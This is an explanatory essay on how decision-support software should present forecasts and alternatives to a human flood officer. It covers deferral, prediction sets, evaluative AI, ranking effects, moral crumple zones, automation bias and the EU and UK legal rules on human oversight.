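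In one test, the network was trained only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and the detector had to pick out dogs. The distance method scored 0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, because the network's training had never required features that separate dogs from cats. Bigger models and more data did not remove the problem. A river model could fail in the same way. If snow has seldom mattered in the valley, the model may have learned to ignore it, and a thaw on deep snow will then look like ordinary rain.

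How much a detector can catch depends on what makes the night unusual, and inputs outside the range of past data are the easiest to catch. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, tested 12 methods that give an interval meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. On five datasets, they trained the models on one part of the data's range and tested them beyond it. The intervals from the 11 methods that always answer contained the true value only 46% of the time on average.

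The remaining method gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new one, and returns no usable range when too few do. It returned none for 98% of the cases beyond the training range. That is the right response, but an officer facing record rain would almost never get a forecast. For concrete older than any in the training data, the method still returned a usable range 3% of the time, and a third of those ranges missed the true value.

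Rare cases within the range are harder. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) shows that withholding the least confident answers improves the accuracy of the rest at every threshold only if the answers dropped at each step are no more accurate than those kept. In tests on film ratings, online shopping and hospital records, this condition nearly always held when the problem was missing data, and a simple count of similar past cases was then a good guide. But the forecast for a rare night is not necessarily wrong, and training a model to spot cases with large errors worked poorly. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the model scored 0.71 on its training data and about 0.62 on new data.

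Counting past cases fails when conditions have changed, because the old cases may be plentiful but misleading. When Doku trained on earlier film ratings and tested on later ones, using counts to decide which answers to withhold worked no better than withholding them at random. Measures based on recent data or on disagreement between several models did better but did not solve the problem.

The air-quality data that Lawal and colleagues used show how a record can go out of date. Models learned from data collected between March and November 2004 to convert a street sensor's readings into carbon monoxide levels, and then ran on data from the following winter. At most 1.6% of the winter cases fell outside the earlier range on any one input, but cold weather and the ageing of the sensor had changed what the readings meant. The share of true values that fell within one method's ranges dropped from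 more than 93% in the earlier months to about 70% from December to March, and nothing in the earlier months gave any warning of the drop. The method that can withhold answers did so for 68% of the winter cases, probably because its data included little similar weather, but it could not detect that the sensor had changed.

The newly paved fields are a purer case, because only outcomes can reveal the change. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a method for deciding when a model should withhold answers as conditions change, relies on batches of cases with known outcomes that arrive after each change. River forecasts can be checked against outcomes every day. Paving should make the forecasts too low on moderately wet days as well, so an agency that checks them could find the problem before a major flood. Daily checks would not help with a change as recent as a tree that fell across the channel an hour ago.

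Selective advice can lose its benefit if the aid misses some of the cases where it should withhold its forecast. Suppose 5 of the 10 unusual nights in the duty officer's example look normal to the aid, so it withholds its forecast only on the other 5. The total loss is then 50 + 100 × (5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.4) = 550 units, the same as for an officer with no aid. The loss could be higher in practice. If people follow selective advice more readily, as they did in Noti and Chen's experiment, the officer will be less likely to question the forecasts that should have been withheld.

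### Handing over at the worst moment

Even a perfect detector would hand over at a bad time. The aid withholds its forecast on the night of the heaviest rain, when wardens are ringing and the officer has had little recent practice. Rain that is outside the record in one valley is often outside it in the next, so one officer may lose the forecasts for several rivers at once. The rejector also estimates the officer's accuracy from past nights, most of them quieter. It may hand over a case because the officer was more accurate than the aid on those nights, even though neither is very accurate tonight.

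Early warning would remove some of this pressure. Officers already see scenarios for the next five days, and a detector can check expected rainfall as easily as measured rainfall. If the detector shows at four in the afternoon that the night's rain will probably exceed anything in the record, the agency has time to call in a second officer and send someone to look at the channel. Early warning helps on nights outside the range of past data, but not when the data are out of date.

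The other reply is rehearsal, and Noti and Chen's design includes some because people have to make an estimate before seeing any advice. Over the session, participants' first estimates matched or beat the algorithm's increasingly often, and the policy showed them less advice. But those estimates came only slightly closer to the true outcomes, so this is weak evidence that the design builds skill.

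An agency could also withhold the forecast on some ordinary nights, following Bainbridge's advice to let operators work by hand regularly. On 50 such nights, the officer would make about 5 more errors than the aid, a loss of 5 units. If the practice kept the officer's error rate on the 10 unusual nights at 40% instead of 50%, it would save 100 units. The size of that benefit is a guess, but the practice would be worthwhile even if the benefit were a tenth as large.

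The aid could also remove its forecast and leave the evidence on the screen. In the second experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, participants who disliked effortful thinking learned more from explanations alone than from explanations with a recommendation, but they were also more likely to go along with the AI when it was wrong.

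## The case for showing alternatives instead of one recommendation

When an aid defers, the officer loses the forecast and gets nothing in its place. Tim Miller would keep the help and drop only the recommendation. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, he compares two friends whom a person might consult about a hard decision, both with a history of good judgement. Bluster always says which decision is right, even when unsure, and then gives reasons. Prudence asks what the person is thinking of doing and gives evidence for and against that and any other idea the person raises, but never recommends a decision. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would choose, three chose Bluster, though the names hint at the answer he hoped for.

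Most current aids work like Bluster, including those with explanations. The explanation supports the answer on the screen and may cover why another option came out worse, but it leaves out the reasons that option might be right.

### Fixation, control and the way people reason

Miller starts with two opposite errors, accepting wrong recommendations and rejecting right ones. He often attributes both to fixation, looking for evidence for one answer without considering others. Officers fixate on the aid's answer if they trust it and on their own if they don't. If the screen shows several options, they have no single answer to fixate on.

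Miller also cites Rudolph's 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists, which complicates the case for showing alternatives. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did badly, but those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. Trainees who settled on an answer quickly and then looked for evidence against it did best. So a longer list of options may not help much by itself. An officer who already favours waiting probably gains more from one good reason not to wait than from five more options.

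A recommendation also determines which option the officer gets information about. Suppose the aid recommends warning the whole valley, while the officer is thinking of warning only the lowest streets. The aid gives reasons for the general warning, but the officer wants to know what could go wrong with the more limited one. In evaluative AI, the officer chooses which options to examine, and the aid provides evidence about them. Miller describes this as keeping control with the decision-maker.

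Last, he argues that recommendations fit badly with how people work things out. He relies on the philosopher Charles Peirce's account of abductive reasoning, in which a person notices something surprising, thinks of possible causes, checks them against the evidence and provisionally accepts the one that fits best. If the river is rising faster than the rain explains, the officer may think of a blocked channel, melting snow or a faulty gauge, and look for signs of each. Given a recommendation, the officer ends up trying to explain why the software produced it instead of why the river is rising, which is what the decision depends on.

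This account fits research by Gary Klein and colleagues, who found that expert decision-makers use intuition to pick out a few likely explanations and then check them one by one. Miller therefore objects to aids that try to replace intuition with slow, structured reasoning. He would have the officer start with a hunch and use the aid to test it.

He limits the proposal to infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore the options. For low-stakes decisions, or when time is short, he thinks Bluster can be useful. He also expects people to dislike the extra work, and admits that those who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. A severe flood meets his conditions on stakes and frequency, but the officer may not have enough time. Rain forecast days ahead leaves time to compare options, while a thunderstorm over a small, steep valley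 may leave less than an hour.

### The doctor's responsibility

Richard, Mayag and colleagues (2020), in *What does it mean to provide decision support*, also object to recommendations, but their main concern is who is responsible for the decision. They were designing an aid for ordinary consultations in the public hospitals of Lyon. The doctors there are experts, and the public holds them responsible for their diagnoses. If an aid recommends the wrong diagnosis, the fault may lie with the training data, a programmer or the experts who wrote the rules, yet everyone relies on the doctor to catch the error.

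Checking the aid adds work, and if the aid outperforms doctors, checking it becomes what Bainbridge called an "impossible task". The doctor could then become a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term for a person who is blamed for a system they barely controlled.

Doctors often respond by ignoring the aid. In studies that Richard and colleagues cite, doctors overrode between 54% and 91% of recommendations. Wrong recommendations can still do harm. In another of the cited studies, 30 trainee doctors worked through simulated heart cases, and their accuracy rose when the aid's suggestion was right and fell when it was wrong.

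Richard and colleagues would have the aid find the patient data that the doctor needs, without listing diagnoses, and leave all the interpretation to the doctor. The group's earlier study of more than 12,000 logged events from consultations in Lyon suggested that doctors spend more time searching for data than analysing them. A similar aid for the flood officer would show the gauge readings, the soil moisture and the warden's report about the tree, without a forecast.

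They think this avoids the problem of responsibility, which seems too optimistic. An aid that leaves out a patient's allergy has contributed to any error that follows, and an officer who sees the rainfall but not the snow depth may never think of a thaw. Their argument also covers only routine cases, in which the doctor is competent without help. They accept recommendations for tasks that software does better than doctors, such as detecting eye diseases. In record rain, no officer has the experience that their argument assumes.

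### Comments on the person's own plan

Programs that work like Prudence have existed since the early 1980s. *Medical Plan-Analysis*, by a different Miller (1983), described ATTENDING, which critiqued a doctor's plan for an anaesthetic. It explained the plan's risks and the trade-offs between them instead of telling doctors how to practise medicine.

Researchers call such programs critiquing systems, or critics. *Critiquing systems for decision support* (Irandoust, 2006), a survey for Canada's defence research agency, contrasts them with other advisory software. An expert system takes a description of the problem and produces a solution, whereas a critic takes both the description and the person's own solution, and comments on that solution.

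Suppose the officer enters a plan to warn the riverside at five o'clock. A *comparative* critic works out its own plan, such as warning the riverside at three, and comments on any difference above a set threshold. ATTENDING, a comparative critic, broke the doctor's plan into goals and smaller goals, then evaluated each from the top down using its own solution. An *analytical* critic checks the officer's plan against rules without making a plan of its own. For example, one rule might be that residents need two hours to leave, and another that their route out must stay above water.

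Comparative critics do poorly when a problem has several good solutions, because they flag as wrong any solution that differs from their own. Designers can reduce this problem by presenting the program's plan as an alternative, as they did in a critic for the San Francisco Water Department. But the program still has to produce a complete plan, which will be only as good as the forecast behind it. An analytical critic can work with partial knowledge, much as a spelling checker can correct an essay that it could not write. If river conditions are far outside the model's data, an analytical critic can still check whether a plan gives residents the two hours they need to leave.

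An analytical critic finds only the errors that someone has written a rule for. An officer may take a lack of comments as approval, just as they might misread a withheld forecast. Critics also need a plan to comment on, so they do little for an officer who has no idea what to do. Irandoust describes their purpose as reminding experts of skills they have neglected to apply, which suits a tired officer better than an inexperienced one.

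### Evidence for and against each option

Evaluative AI, as Tim Miller describes it, can also help people who have no plan by starting with a short list. In his example, a tool for diagnosing skin lesions highlights the three most likely of seven possible diagnoses. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, sees the evidence for it (the lesion's colour, scarring, place on the back and occasional bleeding) and against it (its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour). *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a working tool of this kind for skin images.

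To work out how strongly each piece of evidence counts, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, use a quantity called the weight of evidence. For a hypothesis *h* and an observation *x*, it is

woe(h | x) = log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)]

The weight is positive if the observation is more common when the hypothesis is true, and negative if it is less common.

Suppose the soil was saturated on 80% of past nights when the river flooded and on 20% of nights when it did not. The ratio is 4, and its base-10 logarithm gives saturated soil a weight of +0.60 in favour of a flood. If the upstream gauge was steady on 10% of flood nights and 50% of other nights, a steady gauge has a weight of −0.70. When the soil is saturated and the gauge is steady, the weights add up to −0.10, so the odds of a flood are only a fifth lower than they would be without this evidence. An officer who saw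 only the resulting forecast would think little had changed, but one who saw both weights would know that two strong pieces of evidence conflict, and might ring a warden to check whether the gauge is working.

The person can also discount evidence. Le and colleagues multiply the weight of each piece of evidence by a number for its importance. In their example, a doctor sets this number to zero for dense hair in a skin image, because the hair is medically irrelevant even though the model may give it a high weight. An officer could do the same with a soil sensor that has been faulty all week.

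Adding the weights together is valid only if the observations are independent once the outcome is known. Le and colleagues assumed this for the house-price task they used to compare the display with a recommendation. The assumption is less plausible for a river, where heavy rain also saturates the soil, so adding both weights partly counts the same rain twice. Estimating the probabilities is a greater difficulty. Weighing the evidence for a record flood requires knowing how often saturated soil came before such floods, and the valley has never had one. The designer can use the figure for smaller floods instead, but then the display will look more precise than it is.

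### Prediction sets

An aid that shows several likely outcomes needs a rule for how many to include. One of Miller's suggestions is to show every option whose probability is close to that of the likeliest, which leaves open how close it must be. Conformal prediction, a method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, answers this by building a prediction set, a list of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. A common version works as follows:

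1. The developer fits a model to some of the past cases and keeps *n* others aside.
2. Each of those *n* cases gets a score, *s* = 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. A high score means that the model had made the true outcome look unlikely.
3. The developer chooses an error rate α and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold *q* is the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
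4. For a new case, the set contains every outcome for which 1 − *p* is no higher than *q*.

With 99 cases set aside and an error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. If this score is 0.85, the set includes every outcome with a probability of at least 15%. When the model gives 70% to no flood, 25% to an ordinary flood and 5% to a record flood, the officer sees "no flood or ordinary flood".

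The method guarantees that

P(the set contains the true outcome) ≥ 1 − α

Tonight also has a score, but it can't be calculated until the outcome is known. If tonight comes from the same source as the 99 earlier nights, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the 100 scores. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case it is no higher than the threshold and the set contains the true outcome. This holds even for a poor model, though the sets will be larger.

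The 90% guarantee depends on the new score being equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. This assumption can fail. It requires what statisticians call exchangeability, which means that shuffling the cases, including tonight's, wouldn't change their probabilities. If builders have since paved the fields upstream, the river will flood on nights when the model gives a flood a low probability, and new scores will tend to land near the top of the ranking. If they land in the top ten places 40% of the time, the sets will miss the true outcome 40% of the time, even though the screen will still show a 90% guarantee.

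Even if nothing has changed, the guarantee is an average over all nights. In the duty officer's example, sets that missed the outcome on all 10 unusual nights and 91 of the 1,000 ordinary ones would still be right 90% of the time. A developer can set a separate threshold for severe floods, so that the guarantee applies to those nights, but the valley has had only three. With *n* = 3, the threshold's position is 4 × 0.9 = 3.6, which rounds up to the fourth score, and only three exist. To keep the guarantee, the set must therefore include "severe flood" every night of the year. A usable threshold requires at least nine severe floods, or about 120 years of records at the valley's rate.

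### A table of actions and scenarios

A prediction set lists what might happen, but the officer still has to choose what to do about it. Robust decision making starts with the possible actions instead. Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed it for long-term policy problems such as water supply. Planners run each action through a model under many scenarios, often thousands, without first agreeing how likely each scenario is. They look for the conditions in which an action does badly, then improve it or design a new one. They want an action that does acceptably in most scenarios, which may not be the best action in the most likely one.

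A small version could fit on the officer's screen. The losses below are invented, and they combine the disruption of an evacuation with the harm from a flood.

| Action | No flood | Ordinary flood | Record flood | Average cost at 90%, 9%, 1% | Average cost at 89%, 9%, 2% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuate the town | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Evacuate the riverside | 3 | 3 | 43 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 33 |
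| Wait | 0 | 20 | 100 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 90 |

An action's average cost is the sum of each scenario's cost times its probability. If the chances of no flood, an ordinary flood and a record flood are 90%, 9% and 1%, waiting costs 0.09 × 20 + 0.01 × 100 = 2.8 on average. Evacuating the riverside costs 3.4, so an aid that minimised average cost would recommend waiting. If the chance of a record flood rises to 2% and the chance of no flood falls to 89%, the two actions tie at 3.8. Above 2%, evacuating the riverside costs less on average than waiting.

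So the recommendation depends on whether the chance of a record flood is 1% or a little over 2%, and the aid has less evidence for this number than for any other. A record flood is by definition bigger than any in the data. Even 100 past nights just like this one would not be enough to tell which chance is right, because if the true chance were 2%, there would still be a 13% probability of no record flood on any of them.

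An officer who sees only "wait" has no idea how close the decision was. The table can show it. If *q* is the chance of an ordinary flood and *p* the chance of a record one, waiting is cheaper than evacuating the riverside when

20*q* + 60*p* < 3

The break-even value of *p* is 2% when *q* is 9%, and 1% when *q* is 12%. The officer only needs to judge whether *p* is above or below the break-even value, and a call to a warden might be enough for that.

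The best choice depends on the costs as well as the probabilities. If waiting through a record flood cost 200 instead of 100, waiting would cost 3.8 on average at a 1% chance, and evacuating the riverside would be the better choice. Miller acknowledges that evaluative AI does not help people decide how much each outcome matters to those it affects. A table at least shows the values that would be built into a recommendation.

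One way to choose without probabilities is to compare regret, the difference between an action's cost in a scenario and the lowest cost of any action in that scenario. In a record flood the lowest cost is 10, so waiting has a regret of 90 and evacuating the riverside has a regret of 33. Evacuating the town has its largest regret, 10, when there is no flood. Minimising the largest regret therefore means evacuating the town.

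That answer is very cautious, because evacuating the town has the lowest average cost only if the chance of a record flood is above 17.5%. The rule would also select evacuation on a dry night in August, unless somebody had removed the record flood from the table as too unlikely to consider. The rule therefore still depends on a judgment about probability, made when choosing the scenarios. Regret is more useful as an extra column than as a rule, since it shows the officer which action could turn out worst and in what conditions.

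### A list of runways for a damaged aircraft

NASA's Emergency Landing Planner shows alternatives to people who have much less time to choose. It gives the pilots of a damaged airliner a list of runways, ordered from lowest to highest risk. The software, described in *The Emergency Landing Planner Experiment* (Meuleau, Neukom and colleagues, 2011), places 1,000 points in the surrounding airspace, connects each to its 100 nearest neighbours, and searches this network for the best routes to runways within range. Its risk estimate covers the weather, the runway, the emergency services on the ground, the people living under the approach, and how well the pilots can still control the aircraft.

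The list appears in under six seconds, with up to five runways on a page. Codes beside each runway mark its main risks, such as a short runway or low cloud. The pilots can display and change the route to any listed runway.

Five crews of airline pilots each spent two days trying the planner in a full-motion simulator. After a few minutes of normal flight, the simulator introduced damage to the tail or the left wing, and the crew had to choose a runway and try to land. Depending on the run, they had the planner, a plain list of nearby airports grouped by runway length, or a list ranked by risk but without routes.

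In mild weather the planner made no measurable difference, because a large airport nearby was usually the best choice and the pilots could find it themselves. In bad weather they generally decided faster with the planner. In a few especially hard cases, crews with the plain list took more than 20 minutes, while crews with the planner took four or five. The routes seemed to help little, so most of the gain probably came from sorting through the runways.

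The planner did not help more when the damage was worse. Meuleau and colleagues suspect this was because a separate control system kept the aircraft steady, giving the pilots time to compare options by hand. If so, the pilots had more time than many real crews would.

These findings come from few runs, and Meuleau and colleagues call many of them anecdotal. The crews became familiar with the airports and types of damage as they went, and tiredness seemed to cause some crashes in easier scenarios on the second afternoon. To rank the runways, the planner needs to know which speeds and turns the damaged aircraft can still manage. In the simulator, the researchers used damage that engineers had already modelled, but a hole in a real wing may not match any of those models. The ranking would then depend on a guess, as the flood recommendation does in record rain.

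### Options missing from the list

The planner lists only official airports and runways, although Meuleau and colleagues say it could in principle include fields, highways and waterways. A list of runways would not have included the Hudson River, where a US Airways crew landed in January 2009 after losing power in both engines over New York, and everyone on board survived.

No designer can anticipate every scenario. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, identify this as a source of brittleness, an aid's tendency to fail in scenarios its designer did not plan for. Chatzimparmpas and Dimara (2026), in *DARE*, go further and argue that many real decisions don't start with a fixed list of options, because people discover new ones and revise their aims while they are deciding. They want aids that let people set out and change their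 criteria as they go, instead of entering them all at the start.

A missing option can also change which of the listed ones looks best. Suppose the agency could evacuate the riverside and put buses on standby for everyone else, at a cost of 4 with no flood, 4 in an ordinary flood and 15 in a record flood. The largest regret for this action is 5, half that of evacuating the town. An officer who is worried about a record flood and sees only the original three rows may evacuate several thousand people from the town when evacuating the riverside and keeping buses ready would have been the better precaution.

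This objection applies at least as strongly to a single recommendation, which leaves out every option but one. But a list may be more misleading in one respect, because it can look complete. The aid could ask for the officer's own plan before showing the list, then add it as another row. An analytical critic could check the new plan for blocked roads and late warnings even if the designer had never thought of it, though filling in the costs would be harder.

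### When a ranking amounts to a recommendation

If the planner puts one runway at the top of the first page, it has more or less recommended that runway. In *Intelligent Decision Assistance Versus Automated Decision-Making*, Schemmer, Kühl and Satzger (2022) use the term "quasi-suggestive", from earlier research by Silver, for guidance that makes no explicit recommendation but lets people infer one directly. Most of the designs above can become quasi-suggestive. A prediction set may contain only one outcome. In Le and colleagues' method, if all the hypotheses start out equally likely, the model's own choice is the one with the highest total weight of evidence, and anyone can add up the weights. Miller himself warns that showing probabilities may make people fixate on the likeliest option.

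Schemmer and colleagues suggest withholding the recommendation and showing information such as similar past cases or the factors that most influenced the model. But if every past case on the screen ended in a flood, the officer can easily guess the forecast.

The simulator runs suggest that a ranking leaves people some freedom to choose, and that they may use it badly. Several crews were drawn to a 13,000-foot runway at Colorado Springs, which the planner had ranked low because of blowing snow and a strong crosswind. Nearly all who chose it crashed. The top-ranked runway was only 7,000 feet long but had good visibility and a headwind, and crews who chose it generally landed safely. An unranked list would have removed a warning that these pilots needed. But the pilots also considered rough ground near the approach, which the planner's risk estimate left out, and flew gentler turns than it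 proposed. Meuleau and colleagues concluded that the software should include more of this kind of pilot knowledge.

So whether an aid ranks the options should depend on how easily their order could change. If the chance of an ordinary flood were 1%, waiting would remain the cheapest action until the chance of a record flood passed about 4.7%. An aid could reasonably put waiting first then. If the chance of an ordinary flood were 9%, the order would change when the chance of a record flood reached 2%, and the officer would be better off with an unranked table that marks that point.

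## The objection that people are left with blame but not control

Whatever the aid shows, the officer makes the final choice, and the agency logs it under the officer's name. Many agencies and lawmakers conclude from this that the officer is responsible. Critics reply that making the final choice is very weak evidence of responsibility.

Their case starts from Aristotle, who excused people for what they did under compulsion or in ignorance, unless the ignorance was their own fault. On that view, the officer deserves blame for a flooded street only if they could have known what was coming and done something about it. Having the final choice doesn't guarantee that they could do either. On the worst nights, the forecast is least reliable and the officer has had little practice. Other people chose the model, wrote the procedure and set the rota months earlier, but their names aren't in the log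 entry for the night.

### A crash blamed on the pilots

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this position to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it, and so protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Brazil to France, killing all 228 people. The aircraft's computers normally prevented pilots from causing a stall, which happens when the nose is raised so steeply that the wings lose lift. But ice blocked the tubes that measured airspeed, and the autopilot could not work without them. Control passed to the pilots, and the stall protection switched off. One of the two junior pilots in the cockpit pulled the nose up, and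 the plane stalled. They could have recovered by pushing the nose down, and they still had enough height to do so more than a minute later.

But the warnings had become misleading. When the angle of the wings reached 41 degrees, the computer rejected the reading as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Lowering the nose was the right action, but each time a pilot did it, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. The plane hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

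French investigators listed several causes, including the crew's responses, their training and the feedback they got from the aircraft, but American news reports focused on the pilots. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus already knew the tubes could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this plane. Certification rules also shift blame to pilots, because an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, even if the handover then fails.

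The pilots did make a fatal mistake, and a simple correction would have saved the plane. Elish accepts this, and accepts that automation has made flying much safer. But she argues that the two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring computers, and then had to fly by hand in an emergency the computers could not handle. A flood officer whose forecast disappears in record rain is in a similar position, but may have hours to respond.

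### Why a reliable aid is hard to supervise

Bainbridge described much of this in 1983. Researchers now use "control problem" for the tendency of people who supervise a reliable system to become complacent and rely on it too much. People watch a system closely if it often fails, so the danger is greatest when it is right often enough that they trust it more than they should, but still wrong often enough for their inattention to do harm. Experts seem to be as susceptible as novices, and training does not remove the problem. It gets worse when other tasks compete for attention, as when wardens keep ringing.

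The duty officer's aid is in this dangerous range. It makes 56 errors in 1,010 nights, 6 of them on unusual nights. An officer on call 50 nights a year would see fewer than three errors in that time, and an error on an unusual night only once every three or four years. Almost everything the officer learns about the aid comes from nights when it is right or when its errors do little harm.

An agency can avoid the problem in several ways, though none cures it. It can use a tool so obviously imperfect that people keep thinking for themselves. It can automate only the parts of a decision that software does almost perfectly, leaving the person with real work on the rest. Or it can wait until the tool is far better than a human expert, when complacency no longer matters much.

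The result of that last test depends on which cases the agency counts. The aid's decisions are better on average, but the officer does better on unusual nights, when errors do the most harm. An agency that looked only at the average might reduce the officer to monitoring the aid, and lose the officer's judgment on those nights.

### Policies that rely on human oversight

Governments often respond to worries about algorithms by requiring human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 such policies. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that a person must have discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human input. None defines "meaningful" precisely.

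His first criticism is that most of the evidence suggests people can't do what these policies require. Besides the research on overrides, he cites a study of police in London, who judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Explanations often fail to help, and can make people trust wrong answers more.

Green's second criticism is that the promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt a bad tool. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, when sentencing. The court required that judges keep their discretion and see a list of concerns about the program. It upheld the sentence in that case because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to show judges a score that may never change a sentence, and that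 if it may, the court should have asked whether the program was good enough.

Oversight also lets an organisation take credit for a tool and avoid blame for it. Austria's employment service has praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but has also defended it as only a "second opinion". After police in Detroit arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, their chief blamed sloppy investigative work. He himself said the system was wrong 96% of the time. He and the companies that supplied it had more say over its use than the detective did.

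Most of the studies behind this critique gave people one prediction or score to accept or change. Green acknowledges that the Allegheny County call workers caught many of their tool's errors, and the later trial with child-protection professionals also went well. So an agency may be able to show that its officers can oversee a forecast, but it has no good reason to assume that they can.

### What the officer needs

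The policies that require meaningful oversight suggest that a person is responsible only if they understand the system, consider all the relevant information, and have the competence and authority to disagree. The accidents suggest that the person must also have enough time and another course of action available.

The officer needs to know where the aid fails, because a general warning that forecasts are uncertain applies equally to every night. If the developer has found that the model never predicts a flow above a certain level, the officer needs to know that level to tell when to stop trusting the forecast. Otherwise, the officer may reasonably take a steady forecast as good news.

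How much time an officer has depends on staffing as well as the weather. An officer who must review nine rivers in an hour has less than seven minutes for each, including phone calls. With only one river, the same person could compare the forecast with the gauge and ring two wardens.

The officer also needs to see the evidence behind the forecast. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the control room had no direct display of the water level in the reactor. Operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full while the reactor was losing water. They then shut off pumps that were helping to cool the reactor. Newspapers called this human error, though the operators had acted on wrong information. A flood officer who sees only a forecast may be misled in the same way if a gauge used in the forecast has stuck.

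Rejecting the aid's answer achieves nothing unless a better option is available. If a warning takes two hours to reach people and the river will peak in one, the officer can't be responsible for failing to get everyone out in time. An earlier decision, such as sending the wardens home at midnight, may have removed the last useful option.

Finally, the officer must be free to override the forecast. The officers Arnal and colleagues interviewed sometimes departed from the guidance. But if managers question every false alarm that follows an override and none that follows the forecast, the officer has little real authority to override it.

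Each of these is a matter of degree, and so is responsibility. An officer who had all of them and ignored the call about the fallen tree cannot blame the software. An officer with seven minutes and no gauge readings bears little responsibility for the flood, but may still be responsible for a smaller failure, such as never reporting that a camera had been broken for weeks.

### How an aid can steer a choice it does not make

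An aid can leave the choice open and still have a large effect on it. In the earlier table of three actions, with a 1% chance of a record flood, sorting by average cost puts waiting first, evacuating the riverside second and evacuating the town last. Sorting by largest regret reverses the order. The figures are the same and the aid recommends nothing, but a tired officer who picks the top row will wait in one case and evacuate the town in the other, so whoever set the default order has a good deal of influence over the result.

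What an aid emphasises can also influence people's decisions. Green cites experiments in which judges, law students and members of the public made simulated bail and sentencing decisions. Those who saw a risk score gave risk more weight relative to other considerations, and people do this without realising it. A screen that shows the expected depth of water but not the consequences of a false alarm could affect a flood officer in the same way.

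Summaries can be harder to check. Suppose fourteen wardens send reports, one of which mentions the tree across the channel, and the software condenses them to "levels normal at most sites". The officer won't ask about the tree, because nothing on the screen mentions it.

The Home Office, the British ministry responsible for immigration, has a tool that summarises asylum cases for the officials who decide them. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) warns that these summaries can introduce inaccurate information into decisions. It calls the safeguards inadequate and finds no adequate assessment of how such tools affect the quality of decisions.

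Software can also write the justification for a decision. *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025), an article on the Australian public law site AUSPUBLAW, notes that AI could give overworked officials both recommendations to rubber-stamp and reasons for them. An inquiry might then find a well-argued log entry and be unable to tell whether the officer had thought about the decision at all.

Human assistants also select and summarise, and a manager who relies on a briefing is still responsible for the decision. The manager can ask the assistant what the briefing left out. To have similar control, the officer needs the ability and the time to re-sort the table and open the original reports.

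### What the law asks

The EU's AI Act requires developers to design the systems it classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*). These overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names, particularly where a system provides information or recommendations for human decisions.

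These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed them, partly because the technical standards were late. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The amendments also softened a separate duty on staff training. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now have to take measures to support that understanding.

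Article 14 covers several of the officer's needs, including knowledge of the aid's limits and the ability to refuse its answer, but it does not address how many rivers one person may watch. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak remedy, since the bias persists even when people are told to check. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law concentrates on providers and neglects design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce.

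An English flood officer is outside the Act in any case. Article 22C of the UK GDPR, the country's data protection law, has applied since 5 February 2026. Huq (2026) explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that it covers significant decisions that use personal data and rely solely on automated processing. Anyone affected by such a decision can ask to be told about it, put their own side of the case, have a person look at it, and challenge the outcome.

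A river forecast uses no personal data, so Article 22C would not help the valley's residents that night. It might help them afterwards. If software alone rejected a household's claim for a repair grant, the household would have all four rights. If an official considered the software's recommendation and then rejected the claim, Article 22C would not apply, even if the recommendation had strongly influenced the official. This gives an agency a reason to add a person just for appearance. But the person's involvement has to be meaningful, and the UK's data protection regulator said of the earlier law that rubber-stamping was not enough.

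Huq argues that an older duty fills some of this gap. It comes from the *Tameside* case, which the House of Lords decided in 1976. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability, and the education secretary ordered it to carry out a plan to replace them. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time, because teachers had threatened not to cooperate. Lord Diplock considered whether the education secretary had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The education secretary had not informed himself adequately, because he had not found out whether the council could run a reasonable selection without the teachers.

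Huq thinks an authority that relies heavily on an AI recommendation should also check whether the system is suitable and reliable. For a flood agency, the right question would be whether to warn these homes, and a forecast of 3.9 metres is not enough to answer it. Reasonable steps might include finding out how the model behaves in rain heavier than any in its data. An officer cannot investigate that at two in the morning, but the agency, which has the legal duty, could have done so the previous summer.

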